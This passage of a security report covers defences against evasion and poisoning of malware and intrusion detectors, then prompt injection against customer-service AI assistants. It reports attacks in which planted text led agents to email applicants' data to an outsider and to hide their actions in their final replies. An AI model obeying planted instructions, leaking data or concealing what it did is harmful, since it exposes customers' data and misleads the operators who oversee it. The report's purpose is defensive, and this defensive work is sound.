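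An F1 of 0.384 is still low, and the guarantee covers only added features. Herzog and colleagues exclude attackers who remove or disguise suspicious features, and they note that a monotonic model does not prevent poisoning. Such a model may also help an attacker who wants to cause false alarms. If the attacker adds suspicious code to a harmless app, nothing else in the app can lower the score.

### Daily retraining

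Retraining a detector to keep up with concept drift may also weaken attacks built on the old model. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this with a neural network, a convolutional neural network (CNN) and a support vector machine (SVM), which here separates harmless from malicious flows with a flat boundary. They retrained each model daily on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, mixing each new day's traffic with a sample from earlier days. They used FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD to build attacks on the first day's model, then tried those attacks on that model and the next two versions. The retraining data contained no attacks of this kind. The table gives the PGD results in per cent.

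| Model | Accuracy, same day | Accuracy, one update | Accuracy, two updates | Malicious flows caught, same day | One update | Two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 75.0 | 94.6 | 92.9 | 50.1 | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| CNN | 58.4 | 93.0 | 97.1 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| SVM | 15.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

After one update, every model was at least 93% accurate against all three attacks. Accuracy overstates the recovery, because the neural network detected every malicious flow before the attack but missed about 14% after two updates.

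The SVM caught none of the attacks one day and all of them the next. An attack on a linear model keeps working unless the weights change substantially, so one more day of data must have changed this model a great deal. The benefit might be smaller for a company whose traffic varies little from day to day. Three days are also too few to show whether the effect lasts, and the researchers changed the features directly, without using real packets.

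The largest limitation is that the attacker never updated the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an intruder would struggle to get the model's new gradients every day, which is plausible for an outsider. But the experiment therefore measures how quickly stolen knowledge of the model goes out of date, and the new model may be just as weak against a fresh attack. They also expect retraining to do little against blind changes, which use no gradients, and they cite research showing that an update can make a model vulnerable to inputs it used to resist.

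Herzog and colleagues updated eleven ordinary Android malware detectors on clean data every month for 30 months and attacked each new version with full knowledge of it. On average, the attack got at least 95.7% of the detected malware past each of ten detectors, so the updates gave those ten almost no protection against it.

Some detectors performed better when the apps that a simulated analyst labelled for retraining included disguised ones. The attacker's success rate against one detector, DRMD, fell from 100% to 26%, though DRMD's F1 score also fell, from 0.436 to 0.323. The success rate against DREBIN, an older linear detector, stayed at 100%. Retraining can therefore help against an attacker who adapts, but it requires correctly labelled examples of the attack and a model that can learn from them.

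### The same update can admit poison

Retraining a detector on disguised malware can help or harm it, depending on how the files are labelled. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) simulates an owner who uses another classifier to label new files. If that classifier labels the disguised malware as malicious, the update amounts to adversarial training, but if it labels the malware as harmless, the detector learns to do the same. The labels in the Android experiment were always correct, but a company that copies other vendors' verdicts can't assume that its own labels are.

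Attackers may also exploit how an owner chooses new training data. Checking every file takes a lot of work, so some owners retrain on the files that differ most from earlier ones. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, the attacker adds a hidden trigger to harmless files, and an owner following this rule then adds the most unusual of them to the training set. Choosing files at random would make this attack harder, but the detector would adapt more slowly to real changes.

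Many systems keep a store of old examples and mix some into each update so that the model still detects earlier attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) notes that a corrupted example in this store can affect every later update. The daily retraining experiment reused earlier traffic in the same way. If a company discovers poisoning and restores last week's model, it also has to clean the store, or the next update may reintroduce the poisoning.

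Filters can remove many poisoned files from training data. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, used a group of similar models to screen new training files and caught up to 95.6% of poisoned ones while keeping most legitimate files. At that rate, 44 of every 1,000 poisoned files would still get through. Such a filter might not stop a narrow attack, since Lan and colleagues needed as few as five mislabelled files to make one chosen app trigger a false alarm.

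Retraining is still useful, because a detector that never changes suffers from concept drift and gives attackers unlimited time to study it. But an owner who retrains every day has less time to check each batch of data, and should not treat the daily change as a defence without drawbacks.

### Detecting the disguise

Some researchers leave the detector unchanged and add a second model that checks for signs of tampering. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) do this for autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal traffic. An autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large error suggests an attack. They defend against PANDA, which turns 235 packets into an image, applies a gradient attack to the image and converts it back to packets. PANDA changes only the time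 between packets.

Their first detector measures what share of the reconstruction error lies in the part of the image that stores the timing, and raises an alert if the share is at least 16%. It caught 99.7% of 39,058 altered samples and wrongly flagged two of 39,058 unaltered ones. It did much worse on traffic from a smart light bulb, where it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered probes for running services. The second detector, a small autoencoder that takes only the timing as input, caught 98.6% of 1,342 altered samples, with one false alarm.

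These scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch real intruders. The researchers had to round the times to whole microseconds when they saved the altered traffic as packets, and the attack lost most of its effect. They tested the first detector on images that had never been turned back into packets, and the second on saved packets that the original NIDS would mostly have recognised anyway. Their published attack formula also increases the reconstruction error, which should make traffic look more suspicious. If they used that formula in their experiments, the detectors had an easier task than catching traffic that evades an autoencoder.

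The attacker in these tests did not know about either detector. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge this and leave adaptive attacks to future work. Both detectors check only timing because that is all PANDA changes. An attacker who knew this could alter other fields instead.

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (September 2026), Alatawi built eight attacks on one neural network and tried them on fifteen models, using a dataset of 6.3 million flows. Her main defence is a group of tree-based models trained to sort flows into normal traffic, ordinary attacks and disguised attacks. It reduced the average share of disguised attacks that passed as normal to 3%, but the size of the reduction is unclear because the abstract gives the starting share as 41% and the body of the paper gives 56%.

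Combining models without adversarial training did not help. Three such groups let through 52% to 60% of the disguised attacks, probably because their members shared the same weaknesses. Adversarially training single models lowered the average to 25%. Using both methods together stopped seven of the eight attacks completely and let through 27% of the eighth, which estimates gradients by sending the model many queries.

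Alatawi tested the finished defence only against attacks built on an undefended network, using the same eight methods the defence had trained on. Another of her models identified the method used to disguise a flow with 97% accuracy, so the methods evidently leave recognisable marks. The defence may have learned those marks, which an attacker using another method would not leave. She also changed features rather than packets, so some of the marks may be values that no real flow could have. She limits her claims to this setting and this set of attacks.

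Of the defences discussed so far, only the monotonic Android detectors stopped every attack by an attacker with full and current knowledge. Attackers of the Windows detectors could at least query the defended model and adapt to its outputs. A near-perfect score against an attacker who does not know about the defence is much weaker evidence that the defence works, even when the experiment is larger.

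### Defences outside the model

Most companies can't redesign a vendor's model, but they can avoid relying on it alone. A product may combine a model with fixed rules, reputation (how long a file or sender has been known, and to how many customers) and monitoring of what a program does once it runs. If an attack has a 20% chance of passing each of three checks, and the checks fail independently, it has a 0.8% chance of passing all three. But false alarms add up, reaching 0.3% if each check blocks a different 0.1% of harmless items.

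Reputation checks cannot vouch for new legitimate software, and a criminal who takes over an old email account gets its reputation with it. Behaviour is harder to disguise because the malware still has to do its work. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018), by a team mostly from Kaspersky, applied such models to logs of program activity, so that harmless actions added by an attacker could never lower the malware score. The drawback is that a harmless program that runs for weeks may collect enough odd log entries to raise an alert. Behaviour monitoring also takes more computing time than scanning a file, may act only after some damage, and can miss malware that stays inactive when it detects a test environment.

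Vendors can hide a model's scores, as Proofpoint's customers could. Hiding the scores slows copying but does not prevent it, and it stops honest customers from using them to rank suspicious files. elShehaby and Matrawy describe a compromise in which the model adds random noise to the scores it returns. If the noise is fresh each time, an attacker can reduce it to a tenth by sending the same input 100 times and averaging the scores, so the vendor also has to limit or watch repeated queries.

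A faulty update can do more harm in a day than a clever attacker, but a vendor can limit the harm by trying the update on a small share of traffic first. If an email service handles 10 million legitimate messages a day and a new model wrongly quarantines 2% of them, releasing it to everyone would hold up 200,000 messages on the first day. A trial on 1% of the traffic would hold up 2,000 and probably reveal the fault. The vendor also needs to keep the previous model ready so that it can switch back, as Microsoft did to end the Gmail error in Exchange Online. However, a trial makes most customers wait longer for protection against new attacks, and it would miss a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared, like the one that Kaspersky's researchers set to a date a year ahead.

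Quarantining suspicious messages instead of deleting them makes mistakes reversible. Microsoft's *How to handle Legitimate emails getting blocked (False Positive)* describes the procedure for its business email. Users can preview a quarantined message and, depending on the company's settings, release it or ask an administrator to do so. The administrator can send the message to Microsoft for analysis and create a temporary exception for the sender. The analysis shows why the message was quarantined, which may be because of the company's own settings. If those settings were not the cause, Microsoft says, its filter learns from the case and stops quarantining similar messages.

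A successful appeal about one invoice does not release other messages already in quarantine. An administrator must release those by hand. A user fooled by a phishing email may also ask for its release. Because the filter learns from appeals, attackers can use them to poison it, much like the false "not spam" reports sent to Gmail. Allowing only administrators to submit appeals makes this harder, and an exception that expires does less lasting damage than a permanent one.

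### What product tests can measure

Independent tests examine whole products, unlike the academic studies above. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, counts false alarms on harmless files and websites as well as missed malware. MITRE's evaluations imitate the methods of known criminal and state-backed groups and, in recent rounds, have also counted false alarms. Buyers need both detection and false-alarm results because a product can catch every attack by blocking too much.

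Small false positive rates are hard to measure. If a product raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless files, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless items with no false alarms, and the items would have to resemble what the customer's staff use. A company would get better figures for its own network by running a new product for a few weeks in a mode that raises alerts but blocks nothing.

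Comparative tests are also a weak measure of resistance to an adaptive attacker. Testers give every product the same attacks to keep the comparison fair, whereas a determined criminal studies one product and keeps changing the malware until it passes. A company can hire testers to do the same to its own detector, giving them a copy of the product, knowledge of its defences and a fixed amount of time. The useful result is the number of hours they need to get malware past the detector.

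## Defending customer-service assistants

Testers with enough time will probably find a way to mislead a customer-service assistant. The company that runs it usually buys the language model from a developer and can't retrain it against each new trick. But the company can choose a model that resists manipulation fairly well and put filters around it. It can also restrict what the assistant can do, so that a misled assistant does little damage.

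### Training models to rank instructions

The instruction hierarchy ranks the operator's text above the customer's, and the customer's above anything the assistant retrieves. Developers train assistants to follow it using conversations that contain deliberate conflicts. For example, the system prompt might forbid discounts while a retrieved product review contains an instruction to offer one, and the developer rewards answers that follow the system prompt. Wallace and colleagues proposed the first such method in 2024, using three ranks and artificial conflicts, and tested it on GPT-3.5, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

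*IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats prompt injection and the theft of system prompts as failures of this ranking. Models still fail this way, and a good result on one test may not carry over to another. Attacks on SecAlign, a Meta model trained to ignore instructions in data, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, an established set of tasks, and more than four times as often on the more varied tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026).

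Ranking helps only when instructions conflict, so it does nothing about a customer who lies about a lost parcel.

### Marks, filters and repeated attempts

Operators can mark outside text to help the model recognise it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes spotlighting, which labels or encodes untrusted text, and sandwich prompting, which repeats the real task after that text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that even enclosing outside text in simple tags can help. Marking is easy, but it doesn't work if the model ignores the marks.

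A filter is a separate program or model that checks text going into or out of the assistant. Output filters work best on things that ordinary code can recognise exactly, such as a card number or a link to an unknown website. Input filters look for attempts at manipulation, which are harder to recognise. Microsoft combines spotlighting with an input filter called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

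David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filters that judge meaning are better, but OpenAI says they usually miss fully developed attacks, because catching one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out another weakness in filters that check only the topic. An attacker can put a relevant question and an irrelevant one in the same message, and the filter has to pass or block both.

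Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops all 300 of an attacker's attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A simple program can send 300 messages in minutes. If the company makes the filter stricter, it will block more honest customers.

Real attack attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 86% after only ten. Evidently, some targets repeatedly resist the same attacker, while others fail quickly. With extra safeguards, 57.1% of attacks still succeeded within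 200 attempts.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with a fixed list of attacks often greatly overstate how well a defence works against an attacker who adapts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that contestants in a public competition fooled all 13 models they attacked, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

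### What developers reported in 2026

The newest models do better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces July results for Claude Opus 5. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The 15-attempt figure was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test came from the security firm Gray Swan, but Anthropic published the comparison, and its own model came first.

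Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be about 2%.

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that most of the ChatGPT attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. It also described an attack that outside researchers had reported in 2025. The attack, an email written to look like routine office business, worked in 50% of tests.

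Buyers can't easily compare how well different developers' models resist prompt injection. VentureBeat compared documents published up to late May 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for four kinds of use and for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, for known attacks on connections to other services. Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark. None of these figures measures the risk for a particular shop, which depends on its own prompt, tools and data.

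### The NCSC's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to plan for some attacks to succeed. In a December 2025 post for the NCSC, David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, so he recommends making attacks less likely or less harmful. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has powers an attacker lacks and can always be manipulated into using them for the attacker. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

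He assesses the possible damage by imagining that the attacker can use the assistant's tools directly. He therefore recommends using controls in ordinary software to limit what the assistant can do. He also quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's enquiry form then couldn't look up other customers, which would have stopped ForcedLeak. The drawback is that it also couldn't check whether the stranger was already a customer.

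These arguments are more convincing than a low attack success rate on a test because they don't depend on how good the next model or attacker is.

### One refund request

Suppose a customer of an online shop logs in, asks the assistant to refund £120 for a lamp that arrived broken, and attaches the courier's damage report. The same checks apply whether the customer is honest, the customer is a fraudster, or someone else has planted instructions in the report.

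The shop's software takes the customer's identity from the login and passes it to the order system. The model supplies only an order number. If that number belongs to another customer's order, the order system rejects the request, even if an attacker has persuaded the model to make it. Customers who phone need the same kind of second authentication factor as a bank's callers.

The server keeps its own copy of the conversation history and adds each new message to it. It labels everything the customer sent as the customer's text, including any quoted email in which staff appear to approve a refund. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement.

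A separate model with no tools then reads the courier's report. The software accepts only an item number from the order and a "yes" or "no" for damage from this model. At worst, instructions planted in the report can produce a false "yes", which a forged report could produce anyway.

Ordinary code works out the refund and checks that the customer paid £120 for the lamp and that the shop has not already refunded it. The refund tool has no field for a bank account, so the money can go only to the card used for the purchase. The assistant can issue refunds of up to £50 by itself, with a monthly limit for each customer. OpenAI compares this to the way companies' computer systems limit the refunds human agents can give, because customers also tell those agents false stories.

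A £120 request goes to a member of staff for approval. The approval screen shows the order, the delivery record and the courier's report as well as the model's summary, which may repeat a false claim as fact.

When the refund is approved, the software sends a standard confirmation to the email address on the account. The software displays the assistant's reply in the chat window as plain text, so the browser won't run any code in it, and loads no outside images. The shop has to apply the same restriction to every other service that fetches web addresses, because SalesBleed could also send data out through Slack.

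Refund checks can't establish whether an item was really broken. A dishonest customer may still get money back, but only once, for something they bought, and to the original card.

### Separating reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that keep outside text from controlling an agent. In each design, once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design gives up some flexibility.

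| Design | How it restricts the model | What remains possible, or what the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | It picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | It can't handle requests the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | It chooses its tool calls before reading any outside text | Planted text can still change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can still get itself put in the wrong category |
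| Dual LLM | The model with tools never sees outside text, which a second model without tools reads | The second model's output may still contain false or harmful text |
| Code-then-execute | It writes a program in advance, and ordinary software runs it | Planted text can still change the data that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't respond to details that the search left out |

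Two designs suggested for a furniture shop's chatbot are the action-selector and context-minimisation designs. In one example of context minimisation, a customer asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the assistant into a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the customer's message. The model sees only the search results when it writes the offer, so the customer's arguments for a discount have no effect.

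Their analysis of the furniture shop assumes that the assistant's reference material contains no product reviews. Kaya and colleagues found shops where the material did include reviews, so an operator has to check for them before relying on these two designs.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find a customer's email address in a complaint and send the customer a returns form. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL handles such requests. A planning model, which sees the employee's request but not the complaint, writes a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program by fetching the complaint, having a second model extract the address, and sending the form. The second model has no tools, so if the complaint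 contains an instruction to export the customer list, no step in the program can carry it out.

This guarantee is called control-flow integrity. Outside text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step. It can still change the data, for example by making the second model return the attacker's email address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the company's rules before each tool call. A rule might forbid sending customer records to an address that came from a complaint. This protection depends on someone writing good rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that if a company permits email, planted text can still cause the assistant to send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Restricting email to a fixed list of recipients prevents this.

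CaMeL also treats the person making the request as trusted. That suits an assistant for employees, but on a public website that person is a customer and may be the attacker. The shop would still need the identity checks and spending limits from the refund example.

The guarantee can fail when several assistants work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without data rules, and planted an instruction in the database to email job applicants' details to an outsider. They then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The planning models of the first two agents never received the planted instruction. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the agent that sent messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email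 to the outsider. This resembles the ServiceNow attack, in which one agent passed a planted task to another. The researchers propose sending instructions and data between agents separately.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's effect on five models. CaMeL cut the average success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and to zero when the agents also kept instructions and data separate. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test could not show any benefit for that model.

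On a separate set of harmless professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planning model has to write its program before it receives any data. If an order lookup shows that the courier has already returned the parcel to the warehouse, an ordinary assistant can add a step to find it, but CaMeL can't unless the program already allowed for that.

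Other researchers found larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's protection came from runs in which the agent also left the user's task unfinished. Both papers compared CaMeL with their own methods. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output before CaMeL worked reasonably well, and researchers testing it against their own method may have less reason to make that effort.

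*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, with one model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded without the data rules. None succeeded with the rules on, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks. Two other attacks worked without the rules because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. An employee who tells an assistant to "do whatever this email asks" exposes it to the same kind of attack.

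For most shops, a short list of permitted actions is probably better than CaMeL, because most customers want one of a few predictable things. CaMeL makes more sense for an employee's assistant that has to combine several systems.

### Which actions need a person

A company can sort the assistant's actions by how easily it can undo them and how much they could cost, and require staff approval only for those that are hard to undo or could cost a lot. If staff had to approve every action, the company might as well have them do the work.

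| Action | Can the company undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Book a delivery slot or open a return | Yes, easily | The assistant acts alone |
| Refund up to £50 to the original card | Often not worth the trouble | The assistant acts within limits per customer and per day |
| Refund more than £50 | With difficulty | A member of staff approves |
| Change an email address or phone number | Only before someone misuses it | Second factor, notice to the old address and a delay, with staff approval |
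| Send customer records to a new address | No | The assistant has no tool for this |

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 10,000 requests a day. Of these, 8,500 only ask for information, 1,200 lead to changes that are easy to undo, 250 are small refunds, and 50 are large refunds or changes to contact details. If staff reviewed all 1,500 actions at two minutes each, it would take them 50 hours a day. Reviewing only the last 50, at six minutes each, would take five hours, and staff would be less likely to approve a bad request out of habit.

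Sorting actions by their value in pounds is not enough. Changing an email address costs nothing, but criminals used it to take over Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant. Delaying the change by two days and sending a message to the old address lets the real owner stop a change that would be hard to undo. The delay will annoy customers who have lost access to their old address, and staff will have to help them.

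An attacker who can't get £400 at once may ask for eight refunds of £50, so the software should add up refunds by account, card and delivery address. A daily limit on the assistant's total refunds, say £5,000, caps the loss if an attacker uses hundreds of accounts. Once the total reaches that limit, staff handle any further small refunds, so an attacker could also use up the limit to delay honest customers.

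Approval also has to come from the right person. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside website, OpenAI's software may show the user that information and ask for confirmation. This works because the user is the likely victim. In a refund chat, however, the user may be the thief, so asking them to confirm the refund would not prevent the theft.

### Testing before release

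Testers should attack the complete assistant, with its real tools and permissions, on a copy of the system with fictional customers. They need specific goals, such as reading another customer's order or getting a refund above the limit. They should also call the tools directly with another customer's details to catch login flaws like BodySnatcher.

The tests should include vague requests, because Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the text determine what the assistant does. For example, "Deal with this ticket", which employees will often prefer to type, is riskier than "tell me the order number in this ticket".

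When a company tests an assistant, it should measure how many harmless tasks the assistant completes as well as how many attacks fail. Otherwise, it may choose an assistant that is safe only because it does very little. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the prompt, the tools or the model. OpenAI continuously runs automated attacks on its own browser agent to find new tricks before criminals use them.

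An assistant that withstands thousands of attacks may still be vulnerable. If 6,000 similar attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 1 in 2,000, and a more skilled attacker might succeed much more often. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses a case with 6,000 failed attempts but advises against using an assistant where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

### Logs and reports of flaws

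A company needs records of the model's inputs, outputs and every tool call, including those that failed. David C explains that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of refused calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds. For example, a conversation that leads to ten requests for other people's orders deserves attention even if the order system blocked them all.

The company should log the assistant's actions as well as the transcript, because an attack can make the assistant hide what it did. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the assistant's final reply also hid what it had done. The software, rather than the model, should write this log, on a server that neither the customer nor the model can alter. The logs will contain personal data, so the company also has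 to restrict access to them and delete them after a set time.

Outsiders will find some flaws first. The company should publish an address for reports, say what researchers may test, and make sure that whoever reads the reports understands prompt injection. A useful report includes the full conversation, the time, the number of attempts, and evidence of what the attacker gained, such as another customer's data. Because a model's answers vary, a flaw may not appear on the first try, so staff should rerun the attack many times before dismissing it. If the flaw lets someone take money or data, staff can switch off the affected tool while developers repair it. Otherwise the tool may stay open to attack for weeks, as happened with SalesBleed.

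### Handing a customer to staff

The assistant should hand over a conversation when a request exceeds its limits, when its checks disagree, or when a customer reports fraud or asks for a person. The software should create the case before the assistant promises that someone will call. Nikolaou and colleagues' system can check a rule of this kind. In their security-team example, the agent must resolve every incident ticket or pass it to specialists before finishing. The system examines the agent's program before any tool runs and rejects it if any path leaves the ticket open.

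Staff need the conversation, the tool log and a clear distinction between what the company has verified and what the customer has claimed. A note such as "customer says the lamp arrived broken; delivery confirmed; damage report attached" leaves the decision to the employee, whereas "customer is entitled to a £120 refund" encourages them to approve the payment.

A fraudster may prefer to talk to a person, so staff should follow the same identity checks and refund limits as the assistant. Staff also need to be able to freeze an account or reverse a recent change immediately, because a customer who has just lost control of an account can't wait days for a review.
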